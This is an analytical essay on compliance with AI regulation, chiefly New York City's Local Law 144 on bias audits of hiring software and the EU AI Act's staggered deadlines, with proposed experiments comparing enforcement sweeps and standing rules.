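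A September 2025 report provides a rough baseline for such a test. Researchers working with the campaign group ParentsTogether Action spent 50 hours talking to Character.AI's chatbots from accounts registered to children and logged 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. Testers could repeat the exercise with the same definitions and see how many of the accounts still get through. They would also need to test rival apps, since a teenager who moves to a chatbot with weaker safeguards is no safer than before.

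Internal emails might show which pressure mattered most to the company's managers. The families' lawyers could have obtained those emails and used them in open court, but the company and several of the families agreed to settle in January 2026.

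## Compliance with standing AI rules

A sweep is worth running only if firms would have complied less with the rule alone. New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates hiring software, is a good case for studying how firms respond to a rule alone. Employers have had to follow it since 2023, the city has done little to check whether they do, and both academics and state auditors have reviewed what employers published.

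### What the hiring law requires

Many employers use software to rank or reject applicants before a person reads the applications. Software that learned from past hiring decisions may repeat past discrimination. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) therefore bars employers from using such software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the software, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and what the software will assess.

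The audit compares how often the tool advances people of each sex and race. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. Federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 can keep using the tool without breaking this law.

A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones cost $500 to $1,500 each. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe between about $182,000 and $546,500, plus more for candidates it had not notified.

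The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and has relied mainly on complaints. DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, has instructions for reporting an employer that has no audit, published no summary or gave no notice.

### Few employers published an audit

The city council passed the law in November 2021, and DCWP began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. Ten weeks later, Fleischer-Black could find audit results from only five companies, even with tips from lawyers and auditors (*NYC AI Audit Law*).

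Wright and colleagues ran the first large check the following winter. For *Null Compliance* (2024), they had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

Some of the 95% of employers in these figures may not have been breaking the law, either because they didn't use hiring software or because they used it in a way the law doesn't cover. The city's rules apply only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, an employer that bases 45% of its decision on the tool's score, 40% on a recruiter's opinion and 15% on experience needs an audit. If it lowers the weight of the score to 40%, the score no longer counts for more than every other factor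 and the employer no longer needs an audit, although applicants would hardly notice the difference.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and they don't have to tell anyone what they decide. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is not covered or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

Some employers may also have stopped using their AI hiring tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (September 2024) described employers pulling back because of the law. If an employer went back to reading every application, the law would have changed its use of AI without producing an audit. Applicants would have gained only if the employer's recruiters were fairer than its software.

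A longer search, from July 2023 to November 2024, found more audits, with 44 reports covering 116 audits of particular tools and jobs (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published one. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, though not all such software scores or rejects people.

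Many employers also seem to have treated the audit as a one-time task. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports for 2023, but only 13 had a successor for 2024. Some of the other 12 employers may have dropped the tool or put the new report where the researchers didn't find it. But audits cost money every year, and nobody was making employers keep paying for them.

### What the published audits contain

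The employers that did publish an audit were presumably among the more careful ones, yet many of their audits had gaps that a simple checklist would have caught. The law requires the summary to give the date the employer began using the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find that date in 86% of the audits.

Other weaknesses were lawful. An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or no data about its own applicants. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data instead. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which can't show how the tool treats real people.

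Missing information about applicants is a wider problem, since many people don't state their race or sex. Suppose a tool advanced half of the men who applied and 40 of the 80 women who gave their sex. The audited impact ratio would be 1. If another 40 applicants had left the question blank, and all of them were women whom the tool rejected, it would have advanced only 40 of 120 women, and the true ratio would be 0.67. Using the same kind of extreme assumption, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others.

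The results that employers reported were mostly reassuring. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, which is compatible with the first finding because each audit reports many ratios. The good results could also be a product of selection. An employer that received a bad audit could stop using the tool or decide that the law didn't apply to it, and in either case the public would never see the audit.

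The law led some employers to test their tools and publish figures that no outsider had seen. It also gave them a way to look compliant at modest cost. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured no biases influenced its screening features, but the public version of the audit apparently omitted even the number of applicants in each group.

### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DCWP had found one problem when it examined 32 companies that had published audits. The state auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies'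 auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had published the results.

These were potential violations, not proven ones, and one company could account for several. But both reviews covered the same companies, so worse behavior can't explain the higher number. The state auditors looked harder than DCWP, or at least differently. DCWP had a formal procedure for such investigations and could consult the city's technology office, but it largely used neither. A regulator's low count of breaches can therefore be as misleading as the high counts from China's campaigns.

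The way DCWP chose companies also discouraged employers from publishing audits. It took the 32 companies from lists that academics and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. An employer that published nothing could not have been on those lists, so its only real risk was a complaint.

DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools in the two years under review, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). Failures at the city's 311 helpline partly explain the low number. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that when state auditors called 311 with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. But even if three-quarters of real complaints were lost in the same way, people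 would have made only about eight over the whole period.

A more basic difficulty is that rejected applicants seldom know what led to their rejection. The notice is supposed to tell them, but an employer that illegally fails to send one also removes the applicant's best reason to complain. Consumer Reports, which worked with Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, reports in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the documents even when employers publish them. The Dutch gym members who couldn't cancel their contracts were in a much better position, because they could see the breach on their bank statements.

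Defending DCWP in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that the administration that passed the law had provided no new resources for it, and that her agency was not expert in AI or discrimination. She described its approach as "education-first" and said it had not received many complaints.

In its reply to the Comptroller, DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but with only two complaints and 32 light reviews, it had little basis for judging. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised to route complaints properly, review audits more rigorously and monitor whether employers renew them. It refused to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations state auditors had found. Those refusals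 matter more than the promises, because handling complaints better will achieve little if almost nobody complains.

### The city's new approach

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in June 2025. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm carries out these bias audits, say enforcement up to that month was rare and included no follow-up to check whether companies had fixed the problem.

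Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the FTC under President Biden, became DCWP's commissioner in 2026. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the agency now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and has made algorithmic decisions one of its priorities. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools now. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing laws the city already has. A bill from May 2026 would add an AI oversight office inside DCWP to take complaints and recommend cases.

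Under Levine, the agency also ran an enforcement blitz called "Fee-Free February" against employment agencies that charge job seekers illegal fees. In a related lawsuit, one employment agency had to pay about $2.3 million in penalties and almost $1 million in compensation, according to DCWP. Someone who has paid an illegal fee knows it and may have a receipt, so inspectors had victims to talk to. A campaign on hiring software would have to begin by asking employers which tools they use. DCWP could do this without waiting for a complaint, because its commissioner can issue subpoenas.

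The text of Local Law 144 hasn't changed, so it wouldn't explain an increase in the number of employers publishing audits in 2027. Possible reasons would include the new commissioner, the larger staff, the Comptroller's criticism and law firms' warnings.

### Preparing for a legal deadline

A standing rule may have its largest effect before anyone enforces it, because firms prepare for its start date. They can begin complying years ahead, whereas they usually learn of a sweep a few weeks or months before it. This early compliance was weak in New York, at least in public. Employers had almost 20 months between the council's vote and the start of enforcement, but ten weeks after enforcement began, a determined journalist could find results from only five of them.

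Uncertainty about the rules was a fair excuse for part of employers' delay. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2023, but the city was still holding hearings that month on its second draft of the rules. Those rules settled who counted as an independent auditor, what the auditor had to calculate, and which tools were covered. An employer that had paid for an audit in early 2022 might have had to pay for another. The extra six months before enforcement gave careful employers time to do the right audit, but apparently did not prompt the others to start.

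The European Union's AI Act has a longer timetable, with different duties starting on different dates.

| Date | What started or is due to start |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as publishing a summary of their training data |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce those duties, and the duty to make clear that a chatbot or an image is AI |
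| 2 December 2027 | Duties for "high-risk" systems such as hiring software, originally due in August 2026 |

In the year between the first two dates, developers had a duty but faced no fine. Some still hadn't published the form that summarises their training data when the Commission sent its first requests for information, although filling it in is much cheaper than making a model safer. As in New York, a missing document isn't always a breach, because developers have until August 2027 to publish the form for models they released before the duty began.

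A developer that cared only about fines would have treated August 2026 as the real deadline. The Commission also prepared for that date publicly. McNeil reports that on 31 July it presented a new enforcement team and added 38 people to its AI Office. It also opened a channel for users to report breaches. An improvement in the forms that autumn could therefore be due to the new powers, the extra staff or the letters, and attributing it to a standing rule without enforcement would be a mistake.

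Surveys are a poor way to measure preparation. A company can truthfully answer that it is preparing for the AI Act because it has appointed a committee, bought legal advice or listed the AI systems it uses. These steps may be necessary, but they don't change a product. Managers may also exaggerate, as some probably did when researchers telephoned them about pollution fines. A survey might find 80% of companies preparing while a test of their image generators the same week found labels on 20%, and both findings could be accurate.

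Researchers could test compliance with the labelling duty by giving the same 50 picture prompts to each of 30 popular tools in January, July and September 2026. They would record whether each picture carried a visible or hidden mark. Labels that appeared between January and July would be evidence of anticipatory compliance, although a company that also sold its tool in China might have added them to comply with Chinese rules.

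### Did postponement reduce preparation?

Compliance with the duties for high-risk systems is harder to observe because most of the evidence stays inside the company. These duties include managing risks, keeping technical records and making sure a person can oversee the system. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the new date in the table.

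A proposal to postpone a deadline can slow preparation before anyone adopts it. Suppose a maker of hiring software needs six months and €100,000 to get ready for August 2026, so it has to start in February. It thinks there is a 70% chance of a postponement. If it waits until May and the deadline stands, it will be three months late. If each month of lateness costs an expected €20,000, the expected cost of waiting is 30% of €60,000, or €18,000. If the postponement goes through, the company keeps its €100,000 for another 16 months and can build to the final technical standards instead of guessing at them. If that is worth €30,000, the expected benefit of waiting is 70% of €30,000, or €21,000. The benefit exceeds the cost, so the company waits. A company with the same costs that thought a postponement much less likely would start in February.

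These figures are invented, but they show which companies a delay should affect. A company that had already complied in 2025 would have little reason to undo that work, and one whose customer contracts required proof of compliance would also continue. The delay would mainly stop companies that had planned to start late, which are also the ones most likely to need a deadline.

Postponement can arguably improve compliance in the end, because companies that rush to meet an unclear duty may produce paperwork they later have to replace, as New York's early auditors might have. But a second deadline is less believable than the first. A manager who saved money by waiting in 2026 will remember that in 2027, so postponement does the same kind of damage as a sweep that ends exactly when everyone expected.

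Researchers could test this by comparing hiring software with image generators, because both originally faced the August 2026 deadline and only hiring software got such a long delay. They would have to ask makers of hiring software for the same technical records every few months and see whether progress slowed after November 2025 compared with progress on labels for generated images. The comparison would be rough, because a label is cheaper than a risk-management system and companies might have been slower to build the system even without the delay.

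### What a standing rule can do

Supporters of standing rules can argue that New York is an unfair test, since the city passed a law and then barely enforced it. A standing rule does have advantages over a sweep. A company can spread the cost of a new data system over years if it knows the duty will last, but it can't do that for a sweep whose subject it learned eight weeks ago. Year-round checks also favour one-off repairs, as in the example of 100 firms.

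A rule that stays in force can also create businesses with an interest in compliance. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 firms that had carried out New York audits. These firms have a reason to tell employers about the law, and a software vendor that has paid for one audit can offer it to many customers. But auditors also want to be hired again. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards, sometimes when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

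A standing rule also gives a sweep something definite to check, such as whether a summary gives the date of a tool's first use.

The critics' best evidence is how employers interpreted the law when nobody was checking compliance. The rules left employers to decide whether their tools were covered, and it was in their interest to decide that they weren't. Sustained checking would have tested those decisions, and other employers would have learned from the first few disputes which tools were covered. Without such disputes, an employer's lawyer had no official decision to cite against a narrow reading of the law. The same could happen with Europe's high-risk rules, which also leave companies to judge whether some systems fall outside them.

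The slow spread of buttons for rejecting cookies on European websites suggests that compliance with a standing rule can still grow if regulators act occasionally. New York has seen less progress so far.

### A comparison with equal resources

New York had 18 audits among 391 employers, while the British cookie review found a compliance rate of more than 95%. The British regulator checked every website in its group, whereas DCWP reviewed only 32 companies in two years. The checks also differed in depth, timing and the notice that firms had, so it isn't possible to tell from these results which differences mattered or whether announced checks work better.

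A fair comparison would give both approaches the same number of checks, the same inspectors and the same penalties, but spread the checks over the year in one and concentrate them in the other. Whether firms get advance notice should vary separately, because a regulator can also announce steady, year-round checks. Suppose DCWP could carry out 240 careful reviews in a year. It could take 2,000 large employers, divide them at random into four groups of 500, and make 60 checks in each group.

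| Invented experiment | Checks spread over 12 months | Checks concentrated in 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| The city tells the group in advance | 5 a month | 20 a month |
| The city does not tell the group | 5 a month | 20 a month |

Every employer would have a 12% chance of being checked during the year. Comparing the columns would show the effect of concentrating the checks, and comparing the rows would show the effect of giving notice. DCWP would write to employers privately because the other groups would see a press release. Some employers in those groups would still find out, which would make the differences look smaller than they are.

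Researchers would check every employer's website before the first letters go out, at the end of the year and again a year later. They couldn't tell from a website whether an employer without an audit needed one, so DCWP would have to demand records from a random sample of each group. It should do this at the end rather than the start, because a subpoena about hiring software could itself change how an employer behaves.

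Announced sweeps might work better for the yearly audit than for most recurring duties, because an employer that buys an audit for a sweep in March has a valid audit until the following March. If the sweep were annual, even an employer that cared only about passing it would have a valid audit all year.

Instead of buying an audit, an employer could stop using its hiring tool for the three months of the sweep. Suppose an audit costs $20,000, and a recruiter paid $40 an hour takes five minutes to read an application. An employer with 10,000 applications in that period would spend about $33,000 on reading them, so it would buy the audit. One with 300 would spend only $1,000, so it would read them by hand until the sweep ended.

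Evenly spread checks might be enough to persuade such employers to buy the audit. If the city found an unaudited tool and charged for a full year of use at the lowest rate, the employer would owe about $182,000. With a 12% chance of being caught, the expected cost is nearly $22,000, slightly more than the audit. But if the city charged only for the day it found the tool, the employer would owe at most $500 for a first violation, and neither schedule would make the audit worth buying.
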